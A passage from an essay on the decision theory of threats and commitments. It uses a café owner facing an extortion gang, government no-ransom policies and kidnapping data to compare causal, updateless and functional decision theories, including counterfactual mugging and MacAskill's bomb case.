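Suppose instead that in February, before anyone has threatened her, Maya reads police records showing that the gang threatens known refusers with probability 0.3. Refusing then has an expected loss of 30, compared with 15 for conceding. The two policies break even at a probability of 0.15, since 0.15 × 100 = 0.5 × 30, so at 0.3 refusing was the wrong policy from the start. Maya may have had good grounds for believing the probability was 0.1, but she was mistaken, and she should change her policy without waiting for a threat.

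If Maya learned that the gang threatened conceders with a probability below one third, conceding would again be the cheaper policy. If she learned that the gang carried out fewer than 30 per cent of the threats that owners refused, she would do better to refuse even in March, because her expected loss from refusing would be less than 30.

But a single event can bring both kinds of news. Suppose Maya's figure of 0.1 was an average. She had a credence of 0.8 that the gang threatens refusers with probability 0.05, and 0.2 that it does so with probability 0.3. When the gang turns up, she conditions on the visit, and her credence in the higher probability rises to 0.6. This raises the average to 0.2, above the break-even point. If her 0.1 had come from the records of a thousand cafés, one visit would hardly have changed it.

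This gives someone who wants to pay a respectable excuse. It also makes the sensible-sounding policy of refusing until the evidence turns against refusing useless. If Maya adopted that policy with these credences, the first threat would turn the evidence and she would pay. A gang that understood her would treat her as a conceder.

### Parfit's coconut

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, uses threats to argue that a useful disposition can still lead to irrational acts. He imagines two people on a desert island, each of whom can see how the other is disposed to act. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. This works until the threat-fulfiller, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

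Gauthier at first accepted that the islander should keep the coconut and die, because he had good reason to become a threat-ignorer when he did. Under Gauthier's revised principle, the islander may hand it over, because the disposition now seems to have made his life go worse. Parfit then changes the story so that the islander would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has now made his life go better overall, so under the revised principle he should again refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

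Maya's figures produce the same oddity if she has owned the café for several years. If the gang first comes in her seventh year, refusing will have cost her 100, while a conceder would have expected to lose 7 × 15 = 105 by then, so under the revised principle she should refuse. If the gang had first come in her sixth year, a conceder's expected loss would have been only 90, and she should have paid. It is hard to see why one more quiet year in the past should determine whether she refuses today.

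Parfit suggests that Gauthier could instead say it is rational to act on a disposition only while that disposition is making one's life go better. Maya would then pay, and the islander would give up the coconut. But the change would damage Gauthier's defence of promises, because being trustworthy helps a person while he is negotiating an agreement but often only hurts him when he has to keep it.

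Gauthier came to treat threats and promises differently. In 1984 he defended carrying out a deterrent threat that had failed to deter, but his 1994 theory supports only assurances. His later test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, explains why. Suppose the time and risk of wrecking a café amount to a loss of 10 for the gang. If Maya refuses and the gang carries out its threat, it ends up 10 worse off than if it had never threatened her, so by Gauthier's test it should leave the café alone. Someone who keeps a promise usually retains some of the gains from cooperation, but a failed threat produces none. The same test releases Maya from her vow if the gang comes in her first year. Gauthier's argument against carrying out the threat helps her only if the gang accepts it.

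Maya might find it easier to refuse if she could persuade herself that refusing was rational. Parfit grants that this belief could be useful but says its usefulness is no evidence that it is true. If she agrees with him, she will need something other than her opinion about rationality to keep her to the policy.

### When the threatener commits too

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, because the other side must then adapt to those that remain. Maya could keep her money in an account that needs a second signature from a partner abroad. If the gang knows she can't pay, it has no reason to ask her. But the gang's leader could use the same tactic by swearing in front of the whole neighbourhood to wreck every café that doesn't pay, so that backing down would ruin him.

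The table gives Maya's result followed by the gang's, with wrecking a café still costing the gang 10:

| | Gang leaves the café alone | Gang wrecks the café |
|---|---|---|
| Maya pays | −30, +30 | −130, +20 |
| Maya doesn't pay | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |

If neither side can commit, the gang has no reason to wreck anything, and Maya keeps her money. If the gang can commit first to wrecking the café unless she pays, she pays. If Maya can commit first to not paying, the gang leaves her alone. If each side commits before hearing about the other's commitment, Maya loses 100 and the gang loses 10.

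Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, analyse such situations in general. They assume that players commit in a fixed order and cannot break their commitments. A player may commit to an action, or commit conditionally by specifying a response to each thing later players might do. An "extortion" is a set of commitments in which each player does as well as possible given the commitments already made. A player constructs one by choosing the outcome she wants, promising to play her part in it, and threatening to respond to anything else in the way that hurts the others most.

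In a two-player game with conditional commitments, going first provably never leaves a player worse off than going second. This theorem applies to both threateners and targets, so it favours whoever commits first. The result depends on the commitments being conditional. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits first to a single move will lose, but one who can commit to a response to every move will not.

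Going first can also hurt when there are three players. In one of Harrenstein and colleagues' examples, two allies want the same outcome, but one of them is badly placed to make threats. If the weak ally commits first, the third player can force a result that gives the allies a payoff of 1 each. If the strong ally commits first and the weak one last, the strong ally can threaten the third player effectively, and the allies get 2 each. A café owner with no leverage over the gang might therefore do better to let the police or a trade association commit first.

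This theory relies heavily on a fixed order of commitment. If two players commit at the same moment, one vowing to copy the other's move and the other vowing to do the opposite, no pair of moves allows both to keep their word. Harrenstein and colleagues avoid such clashes by assuming an order, but they leave open what determines it. In practice, the order may be the main thing in dispute. Maya says that she had a policy of refusing before the gang ever came to her street, and the gang's leader says that he swore his oath years before she opened. When each side gains by committing first, they are in a commitment race, and both may commit before they have thought enough.

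Better prediction does not clearly help the target. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers parties who can simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener might foresee this and give up. It is just as plausible that the threatener commits to carrying out the threat, and that the target foresees this and pays. If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage. Suppose Maya can read the gang's intentions perfectly, while the gang knows nothing about hers. The gang can then commit to its threat, confident that she will notice.

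Something outside the basic game has to favour one side, and one possibility is a counterthreat. In the essay's example, Alice can destroy $10,000 belonging to Bob at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. If Bob is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of her money, at a cost of $1,000 to himself, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. But Bob gains nothing by retaliating once the damage is done, so he has to make his own threat credible.

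Paying one gang may also encourage others to try. If paying the first brought three more to the café with the same demand, and Maya paid them all, she would lose 120, so she would do better to refuse the first one even now. Most people also expect to be victims of extortion more often than they expect to profit from it, so they have a reason to support those who refuse, although each would rather leave that burden to someone else.

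### Governments that vow never to pay

Governments that publicly promise never to pay kidnappers face the same problem as Maya. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave economists their standard account of such promises in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not build dams there. People expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams. Economists call the original plan time inconsistent, or dynamically inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments can do better by following rules that are hard to change than by choosing what looks best on each occasion.

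Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages will fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain by it. If they take hostages, the government either concedes or refuses.

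Some invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. To the terrorists, a concession is worth 10, a refusal −2 and a failed attempt −4. If they think the government will concede with probability q, an attack is worth

0.5 × [10q − 2(1 − q)] − 0.5 × 4 = 6q − 3.

They attack only if q is above one half, so a vow never to concede will stop them if they believe it. Suppose, however, that holding hostages brings them publicity, so that even a refusal is worth 5 to them. An attack is then worth 2.5q + 0.5, which is positive even if they are certain that the government will never concede. Refusing cannot deter them, but better security can. If only one attempt in five succeeds, an attack is worth q − 2.2, which is always negative because q cannot exceed 1.

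In Lapan and Sandler's model, the government also does not know beforehand how bad the consequences of refusing will be. It makes its vow with an ordinary hostage in mind, and then the kidnappers seize someone whose death it finds much harder to accept. If the government had allowed for a few such cases when it chose its policy, it has only been unlucky. If it had never realised how bad the consequences could be, it has learned that the calculation behind the vow was wrong.

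According to Sandler and Arce, Lapan and Sandler show that a vow to refuse terrorists' demands works if four conditions hold. The terrorists must believe it, the government must know in advance what it will face, the terrorists must gain only from concessions, and security must be good enough to defeat their attempts. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these holds in practice. A constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty might make the vow more credible by taking the decision away from whoever is in office during the crisis.

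Governments have often broken pledges not to make concessions to hostage-takers. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. In 2013 the G8 countries pledged not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024, *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*).

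Voters can hold a government to its vow by punishing it for paying, but their support for the vow may be weakest during a kidnapping, when it is most needed. In a survey of 301 Americans, Mertes and colleagues found moderate agreement that the government should never concede to terrorists, averaging 4.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a later experiment, information about the benefits of concessions made people more willing to support them. Newspapers provide that kind of information during a kidnapping when they name the hostage and interview the family, but they can't identify the people who would have been kidnapped if the government had been known to pay.

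The American vow began as President Nixon's answer to a reporter, not as a calculated policy. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces it to March 1973, when the group Black September was holding diplomats in Khartoum and demanding, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Asked about that demand, Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian, and his answer became general policy. Nixon refused after the threat had arrived, as Maya must, but he had not compared the two policies beforehand.

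### Does refusal deter kidnappers?

The worked example assumed that the gang threatens refusers a fifth as often as conceders. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether kidnappers also target refusers less often.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) draws on a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Americans were the largest group (225), followed by Italians (148), French (143) and Britons (137). The United States and Britain refuse to pay, while Italy and France have paid, so there is no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its hostages. A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton similarly found that jihadist groups usually seize whoever is within reach, and that nationality has more influence on what happens to hostages afterwards.

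Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016) instead looked at changes over time. According to Jenkins, they grouped countries by how often their hostage crises ended in concessions, and used a statistical model to test whether successful demands led to more kidnappings. For 2001 to 2013, they estimated that kidnappers' successes led to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. They concluded that the United States and Britain had avoided such an increase by refusing to pay.

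These findings are less contradictory than they look. Many Americans work in dangerous places and many groups are hostile to their government, so Americans could be the most frequent victims and still be safer than they would have been under a policy of paying ransoms. Comparing national totals doesn't account for these differences. Following countries over time partly solves this, but kidnappings may rise after a ransom for other reasons. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. The numbers are also small. He counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year.

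Even if refusal does deter some kidnappers, it may not deter enough of them. According to New America, 81 per cent of the hostages from the European Union whom jihadist groups held went free, leaving Britain out of the count. The figure was 33 per cent for British hostages and 25 per cent for Americans. Suppose that the whole difference between Europeans and Americans is due to ransom policy, and take Brandt, George and Sandler's highest estimate of how much paying encourages kidnapping:

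| | Kidnappings | Share not freed | Hostages not freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country refuses | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Country pays | 187 | 19% | about 36 |

On these figures, refusing to pay roughly halves the number of kidnappings but makes each one about four times as likely to end badly, so more hostages die overall. The figures are too rough to settle the matter. Jihadists' hostility to the United States probably explains part of the difference in outcomes. If 40 per cent of American hostages would not have come home even under a policy of paying, the two policies would do about equally well. The table also leaves out people whom terrorists later kill using the ransom money.

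Jenkins, who has advised families, firms and churches on kidnappings since the 1970s, thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnappers is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters them. Paying could encourage kidnapping even though refusing often fails to deter it, if some kidnappers want things that no ransom policy can deny them, such as publicity, a shield against air strikes, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame the government. In Maya's city, such kidnappers would explain why refusers still face a threat one year in ten. Jenkins also found that kidnapping declined mainly where the authorities caught the kidnappers and destroyed their organisations.

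A government's refusal deters even less when someone else is willing to meet the demands. Hijackers who took an American airliner to Lebanon in 1985 demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. The United States offered only a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon. Israel released some prisoners during the talks and 700 more afterwards, but denied that the first releases were connected to the hijacking. Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Their demands on the companies rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

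### Forbidding everyone to pay

If families and companies undermine a government's refusal by paying ransoms, the government can forbid them to pay. Italy and Colombia both did so for a time, with little apparent effect on kidnapping. Jenkins warns that such a ban may only lead people to negotiate in secret. A ban also gives the government a second commitment it may not want to keep. A law that punishes people for paying could deter kidnappers if families obeyed it, but once a mother has paid for her son's release, few prosecutors would want to put her on trial. President Obama said in 2015 that the United States would not prosecute hostages' families for paying, and Justice Department officials have said that they never considered doing so.

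Some governments have tried narrower bans on paying ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money. North Carolina barred its public agencies from paying in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. In 2025 the British government proposed a ban covering public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Officials are easier to bind than grieving families because they spend public money and must account for it. But a hospital that cannot open its patients' records may lose much more by refusing than by paying, and the patients had no say in the policy. A ban that covers only public bodies could also send attackers to private companies, much as the Argentine guerrillas turned from officials to executives.

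## Does judging by one's earlier beliefs remove the inconsistency?

Unlike a ban on paying, updateless choice leaves the decision with the person who receives the demand, but she makes it using her earlier credences, which leave out what she has learned since. In March, Maya would answer the gang using her January credences, which favoured refusing, so she would refuse even if she were selling the café in December.

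### Choosing a policy from a fixed prior

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which *Timeline of decision theory* traces to Vladimir Nesov in March 2009. A stranger who predicts people very well tells Maya that he has just tossed a fair coin. If it had landed tails, he would have given her $1,000, provided he predicted that she would pay him $100 on heads. It landed heads, so he asks her for the $100. They will never meet again.

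An updateless agent first fixes a prior, the set of credences from which she will judge everything. Here it gives heads a probability of 1/2. She then lists the policies open to her, each of which names an act for everything she might observe. Maya has nothing to decide on tails, so she has only two policies. She scores each by its expected utility under the prior, including its effect on what the stranger predicts:

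| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −100 | +1,000 | 450 |
| Refuse on heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She looks at what has happened only after she has chosen the best policy, and then does what it prescribes. She hands over $100, even though she can see that the coin landed heads and that she will get nothing for it. If the stranger is right with probability p, a policy of paying is worth 500p − 50 and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − p), so paying is the better policy whenever p is above 0.55.

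McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E is a possible course of events, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and, on receiving any input, looks up what that policy prescribes. As long as she remembers the policy, she never has to work out another expected utility.

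Judging by one's earlier beliefs removes the inconsistency that comes from changes in belief. By the standards she had in the desert, the hitchhiker went wrong in the city because she stopped counting how her policy affected her chance of reaching it. An updateless agent keeps counting that effect and always ranks policies by the same sum, so her ranking can't change between making a plan and carrying it out. She also doesn't need a rope or a penalty, since she already does what she would have bound herself to do. But the procedure holds only her beliefs constant. If she scores policies by whatever she currently wants, she can still plan on Sunday to save and then spend the money on payday.

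Under updateless choice, Gauthier's unlucky farmer should also help with the harvest, even when it leaves him with nothing, because promising to help whatever happened was his best policy at the start. The farmer at least had his neighbour's help, whereas Maya, in counterfactual mugging, could have gained only if events had gone differently. By Gauthier's test she should keep her $100, since paying leaves her worse off than if she had never had a policy.

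### What an updateless agent still learns

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because her policy can make her actions depend on what she observes. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The more probability she gave to the colour drawn, the better she scores. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls: 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent who conditioned on each draw would state the same probabilities.

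Choosing among policies is more flexible than conditioning on observations. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that an agent who chooses a policy can always act as if she were conditioning on her observations, but an agent who conditions can't always act as the best policy requires.

The two methods can give different answers when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done in a different situation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows this with a card game that it describes as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice looks at a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low and she shows it, Bob will say 0 and she will lose nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards,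 Bob will know that any card she hides is high.

| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards, hide high ones | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

An updateless Alice hides her low card and loses a quarter of a dollar that she could have kept by showing it. This problem is closer to ordinary life than counterfactual mugging. A press officer who denies every false rumour will give away the true ones by her silence, so she has a reason to refuse to comment on any rumour, including a false one she could deny today.

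### Where the theories came from

Dai was thinking about how to design an artificial agent, which he pictured as a program that might run in several places at once, for instance in its own body and in the head of someone predicting it. When the program receives an input, it works out what would follow, everywhere it runs, if it returned one output instead of another. It disregards the places where its answer would make no difference, but it never sets the probability of anything to zero and starts again from what remains, as an agent who conditions does.

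Dai's first version had a flaw. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20, but pays only if she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If the coin lands heads, and she chooses an act for heads alone while 90 per cent sure that she would have taken the $10 on tails, then taking $10 is worth $9 to her and taking $20 is worth only $2. She would reason the same way on tails, so she would take $10 however the coin landed. Dai fixed this by having her choose the whole policy at once, as in the steps above, which leads her to choose "take $20 either way".

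*Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, develops a closely related idea. A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Suppose she and a psychological twin, in separate rooms, can each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because she can't affect her twin's choice and defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because she and her twin are following the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion.

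An evidential decision theorist would also cooperate, but she goes wrong in a different case, where smoking is harmless but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. She gives up smoking because lighting up would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should smoke, since the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. They contrast this case with Newcomb's problem by considering which commitments a causal decision theorist would pay to make. A causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself, before the prediction, to leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, but would have no interest in binding herself not to smoke.

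In functional decision theory, as MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the agent is updateless and also treats her decision rule as a logical object whose output determines what every copy of her does. Updatelessness alone is enough for her to leave the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent, but she also needs the logical view to cooperate with her twin. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented the theory to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

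The most similar academic proposal to it came from the dispute about Eve and her infinitely divided apple. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argued that this claim has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected. His alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It has causal and evidential versions and doesn't refer to programs or functions.

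### The bomb

In the best-known objection, following the advice is fatal. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes two open boxes, Left and Right, one of which the player must take. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the player would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put nothing in it. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The player is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn or care which box the player took.

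Under a prior that doesn't include seeing the bomb, a policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. A policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb almost certainly costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values avoiding that death at less than $10²⁶, so a player with those values should take Left even after seeing the bomb, and burn to death.

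MacAskill thinks any theory of rational choice should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most. The player knows that Right costs $100 and Left kills her, so the principle requires her to take Right. But it also forbids the hitchhiker to pay once she has reached the city, so people who think she should pay have already rejected it. The bomb case shows that they may also have to accept choosing certain death over losing $100.

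Abram Demski defended the verdict in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers fare under that account. If a trillion trillion people with the policy of taking Left went through the predictor's procedure, about one of them would burn and the rest would save $100 each. That describes the policy fairly, but the player looking at the bomb already knows that she is the one who will burn if she follows it.

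An updateless agent's choice in this case also depends on what the predictor's simulated player saw, as another comment on MacAskill's essay explains. If the simulated player saw an empty box, she would have taken Left, so a real player who sees a bomb has encountered the predictor's one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. A policy of taking Right when she sees a bomb then does her no harm, so an updateless agent takes Right. If the simulated player saw a bomb too, the real one can't tell which of the two she is. A selfish person would still take Right, since burning matters to her only if she is real, but an updateless agent takes Left because she counts what happens to every copy of her equally.

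On a more modest reading of these theories, taking Left is irrational. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who expects blackmail should bind herself not to pay, if she can do it before the blackmailer makes up his mind. Nobody can list every situation like that, but a person could make a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to be committed to. Decision theory could then still be used to determine which choices are rational, and a separate theory of commitment to determine which irrational ones a person should hold herself to. This gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory, without requiring anyone to believe that she can influence the past.

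On this reading, the player in front of the bomb is terrified and knows that Right would save her. She also knows that her earlier self would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to save $100. She takes Left out of loyalty to that self. This makes the act easier to understand, since people sometimes die to keep their word.

This approach also depends on whether such a commitment binds. Supporters compare it to deciding at night to get up early, and they admit that nobody knows whether it would hold when a life was at stake. The students who kept to their plans in York, Rome and Bari had only a few euros or pounds to lose. If the player's resolve would give way at the sight of the bomb, the predictor will have foreseen it, and she gains nothing by having made the commitment. A commitment that Maya makes today can also cause a blackmailer to leave her alone tomorrow,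 but it can't affect what a predictor who died last year thought. Supporters reply that hardly anyone has yet been predicted closely enough for this to matter.

### Best by whose lights?

DiGiovanni objects to the claim that an updateless agent follows the best policy. In the game with two transparent boxes, leaving the $1,000 behind makes the most money only from the point of view of someone who doesn't know what the boxes contain, and the player does know. Anyone who calls the policy best is assuming that the ignorant point of view is the one that counts, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. DiGiovanni grants that it might be useful to convince oneself before the game that updatelessness is rational.

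Demski answered a similar complaint by saying that updateless decision theory has a clear standard of success, which is expected value according to its own prior. MacAskill had challenged this standard with a sandwich example. Suppose his prior was that he prefers avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by his prior, yet he should obviously order hummus. Demski replied that "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado" by that same prior. This reply works for the sandwich because nobody is rewarding or punishing MacAskill for what he would have ordered with different tastes. It doesn't help with the bomb, where the best policy by the prior and the best choice by current beliefs involve different boxes.

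Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that asking who ends up better off can't settle the dispute either. He imagines a blackmail target who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 and will never be blackmailed again. Functional decision theory implies that the target should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since the target can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

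The café owners in Maya's city can be compared in two ways. Among those the gang has threatened, owners who pay lose 30 and owners who refuse lose 100. Among all owners, threatened or not, those who would refuse lose less on average. Both comparisons are correct, and each side in the dispute cites the one that supports its view. But even the second doesn't always favour functional decision theorists. Schwarz points out that somebody might dislike them and offer them only bad options, in which case a sensible engineer would build some other kind of agent.

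Schwarz also offers a rival explanation of why refusing can look so sensible, which is that an agent who cares about the right things will refuse without any new theory of choice. If giving in would hurt Maya's pride by more than 70, then paying leaves her worse off by more than 100 in all, and causal decision theory implies that she should let the gang wreck the café. Her January and March selves then agree. MacAskill proposes keeping causal decision theory but applying it to characters and rules as well as to acts. On this view, refusing can be wrong even when it is right to be the sort of person who refuses.

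Most people who stand up to blackmailers probably do so out of pride. But the pride has to be real and about the right strength. An owner who values her pride at only 50 will pay when the gang arrives, and a gang that knows her well will treat her as a conceder. MacAskill's proposal describes her predicament accurately but does not resolve it.

Other criticisms apply to the functional theory in particular. Its followers must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and Schwarz says there are no good models for reasoning from impossible suppositions. In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the matter as an open problem. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical thing is computing. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one.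 It may be giving the negative of each sum, or it may be giving the ordinary sum in a country where the minus sign means "positive". If nothing about the machine determines which function it computes, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running the player's algorithm.

Schwarz adds a case in which functional decision theory makes its followers miserable. A man is certain that having children would ruin his life, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist, even unhappily, so the theory tells him to have children. These criticisms apply much less to someone who merely chooses a policy from a prior and works out its effects causally. She could still pay the driver in the desert, but she would defect against her twin.

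### Can causal reasoning do the same work?

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defends causal decision theory but concedes some of the updateless verdicts and explains them differently. Neal argues that philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for 57 years because they haven't asked how the predictor makes its predictions. With the usual prizes, evidential decision theory favours leaving the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. A predictor could plausibly reach that accuracy today from statistical patterns in data such as people's ages, birthplaces and school grades. Neal thinks someone facing such a predictor should clearly take both boxes.

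A functional decision theorist might well agree with him there. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A Scot who changes her mind is still a Scot, so the prediction doesn't depend on how she reasons. MacAskill counts this against functional decision theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction.

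Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. He thinks functionalists about consciousness should accept that a simulation of a mind is conscious. If it is, a player deciding what to do can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and cares about the real player's winnings either way. Taking one box then gains an expected $500,000 because she might be the simulation, and costs an expected $500 because she might be the real player. Causal decision theory therefore favours taking one box, without any updatelessness.

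The same reasoning works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose that whenever the coin lands tails, the stranger simulates Maya seeing heads. When she sees heads, she is equally likely to be the real Maya, who loses $100 by paying, or the simulated one, whose payment wins the real Maya $1,000. The expected value of paying is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450, the same as in the updateless calculation.

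This explains much of the appeal of updateless choice, but only when the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Maya's neighbour knew whether she would fill the tank because he is a good judge of people, and the gang knows which owners pay because it asks around. Neither runs a copy of her that might mistake itself for Maya, so she can be quite sure that she is the real one, and this argument doesn't apply to her.

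### Which earlier beliefs?

An agent who no longer judges by what she now knows has to judge by something else. In the hitchhiker's case the choice is easy, because there was a time in the desert when she understood the bargain but didn't yet know whether she would be rescued. The stranger explained the game to Maya after the coin had landed, so she never knew the rules without also knowing the result, and nobody ever held the prior under which she should pay.

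DiGiovanni can see why an earlier self might want to bind a later one, but he objects that sometimes there was no earlier self. A person can't ask what she would have committed to before she knew whether she would exist, because she wasn't there to commit to anything. A defender could answer that the prior is only a way to score policies and doesn't have to be anyone's actual beliefs. But then the defender can't appeal to loyalty to one's past self, which made the player's death in front of the bomb understandable.

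An agent who has earlier selves must still choose which one's beliefs to judge by. Cole Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found no agreement on how far back an agent should go. He thinks the strongest and perhaps the original view is that she should go back as far as possible, even to before she existed, in case someone considered her likely behaviour when deciding whether to create her. From that standpoint, she would know nothing about the world except what pure reason could tell her. Going back only part of the way is also a problem, because someone brought up in a religion she has since rejected would not want to live by the policy that looked best to her at the age of eight.

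The choice also matters in ordinary cases. When Maya was unsure how often the gang threatens refusers, conditioning on its visit raised her estimate above the break-even point of 0.15, so she could justify paying. An updateless Maya can't justify paying this way, because she judges by her January figures. Those already allowed for a visit, and by them refusing is better whether or not the gang has come.

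But suppose a better-informed person in January would have put the chance that the gang threatens a refuser at 0.25 instead of 0.1. Refusing would then have had an expected cost of 25, compared with 15 for conceding, so conceding would have been the right policy. Maya can partly guard against this by adopting the policy "refuse, unless police records show that the gang threatens refusers more than 15 per cent of the time", as long as the gang can't doctor the records. But if she let the visit itself count as evidence in the same way, she would become a conceder. So on the one piece of evidence that the gang controls, she has to keep relying on what she thought in January, even if she was badly wrong.

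Wyeth prefers that an agent commit herself based on what she knows now. She considers the predictors she may meet, chooses the best policy by her current beliefs, and binds herself to it. This would protect Maya from future muggers and blackmailers, though she would keep her $100 if the coin had already landed heads. Wyeth concedes that the result is untidy, because an agent who could rewrite herself from the moment she came into existence would make her most lasting commitments when she knew least. He finds the same problem in updateless theories.

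### When thinking is learning

Now suppose the stranger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, he asks for $100. If it is even, he gives $1,000 to anyone he predicts would have paid had it been odd. Maya doesn't know which it is, so she gives each a credence of 1/2, and the policy of paying is worth $450, as before. She then works out the digit and finds that it is odd.

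She learned the digit's parity by thinking, without being shown anything, and she also has to choose her policy by thinking. The digit could not have been even in the sense that the coin could have landed tails. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for learning a mathematical fact this way, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Dai avoided the problem by assuming that his agent had some "mathematical intuition" that would supply the missing credences, but he left open how it would work.

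To be updateless about arithmetic as well as coins, Maya must judge by the credence she had before she did the sum. Wyeth thinks this makes a bad situation much worse, since she might follow a stupid strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics. Suppose the stranger comes back every week and picks each new digit by a published formula. Maya checked the formula carelessly before she fixed her prior, and was certain that it picks odd and even digits equally often, but it picks only odd ones. Paying is a good policy if the chance of an even digit is above 1/11. Her prior puts that chance at 1/2, so she pays every week, and after a year she has lost $5,200.

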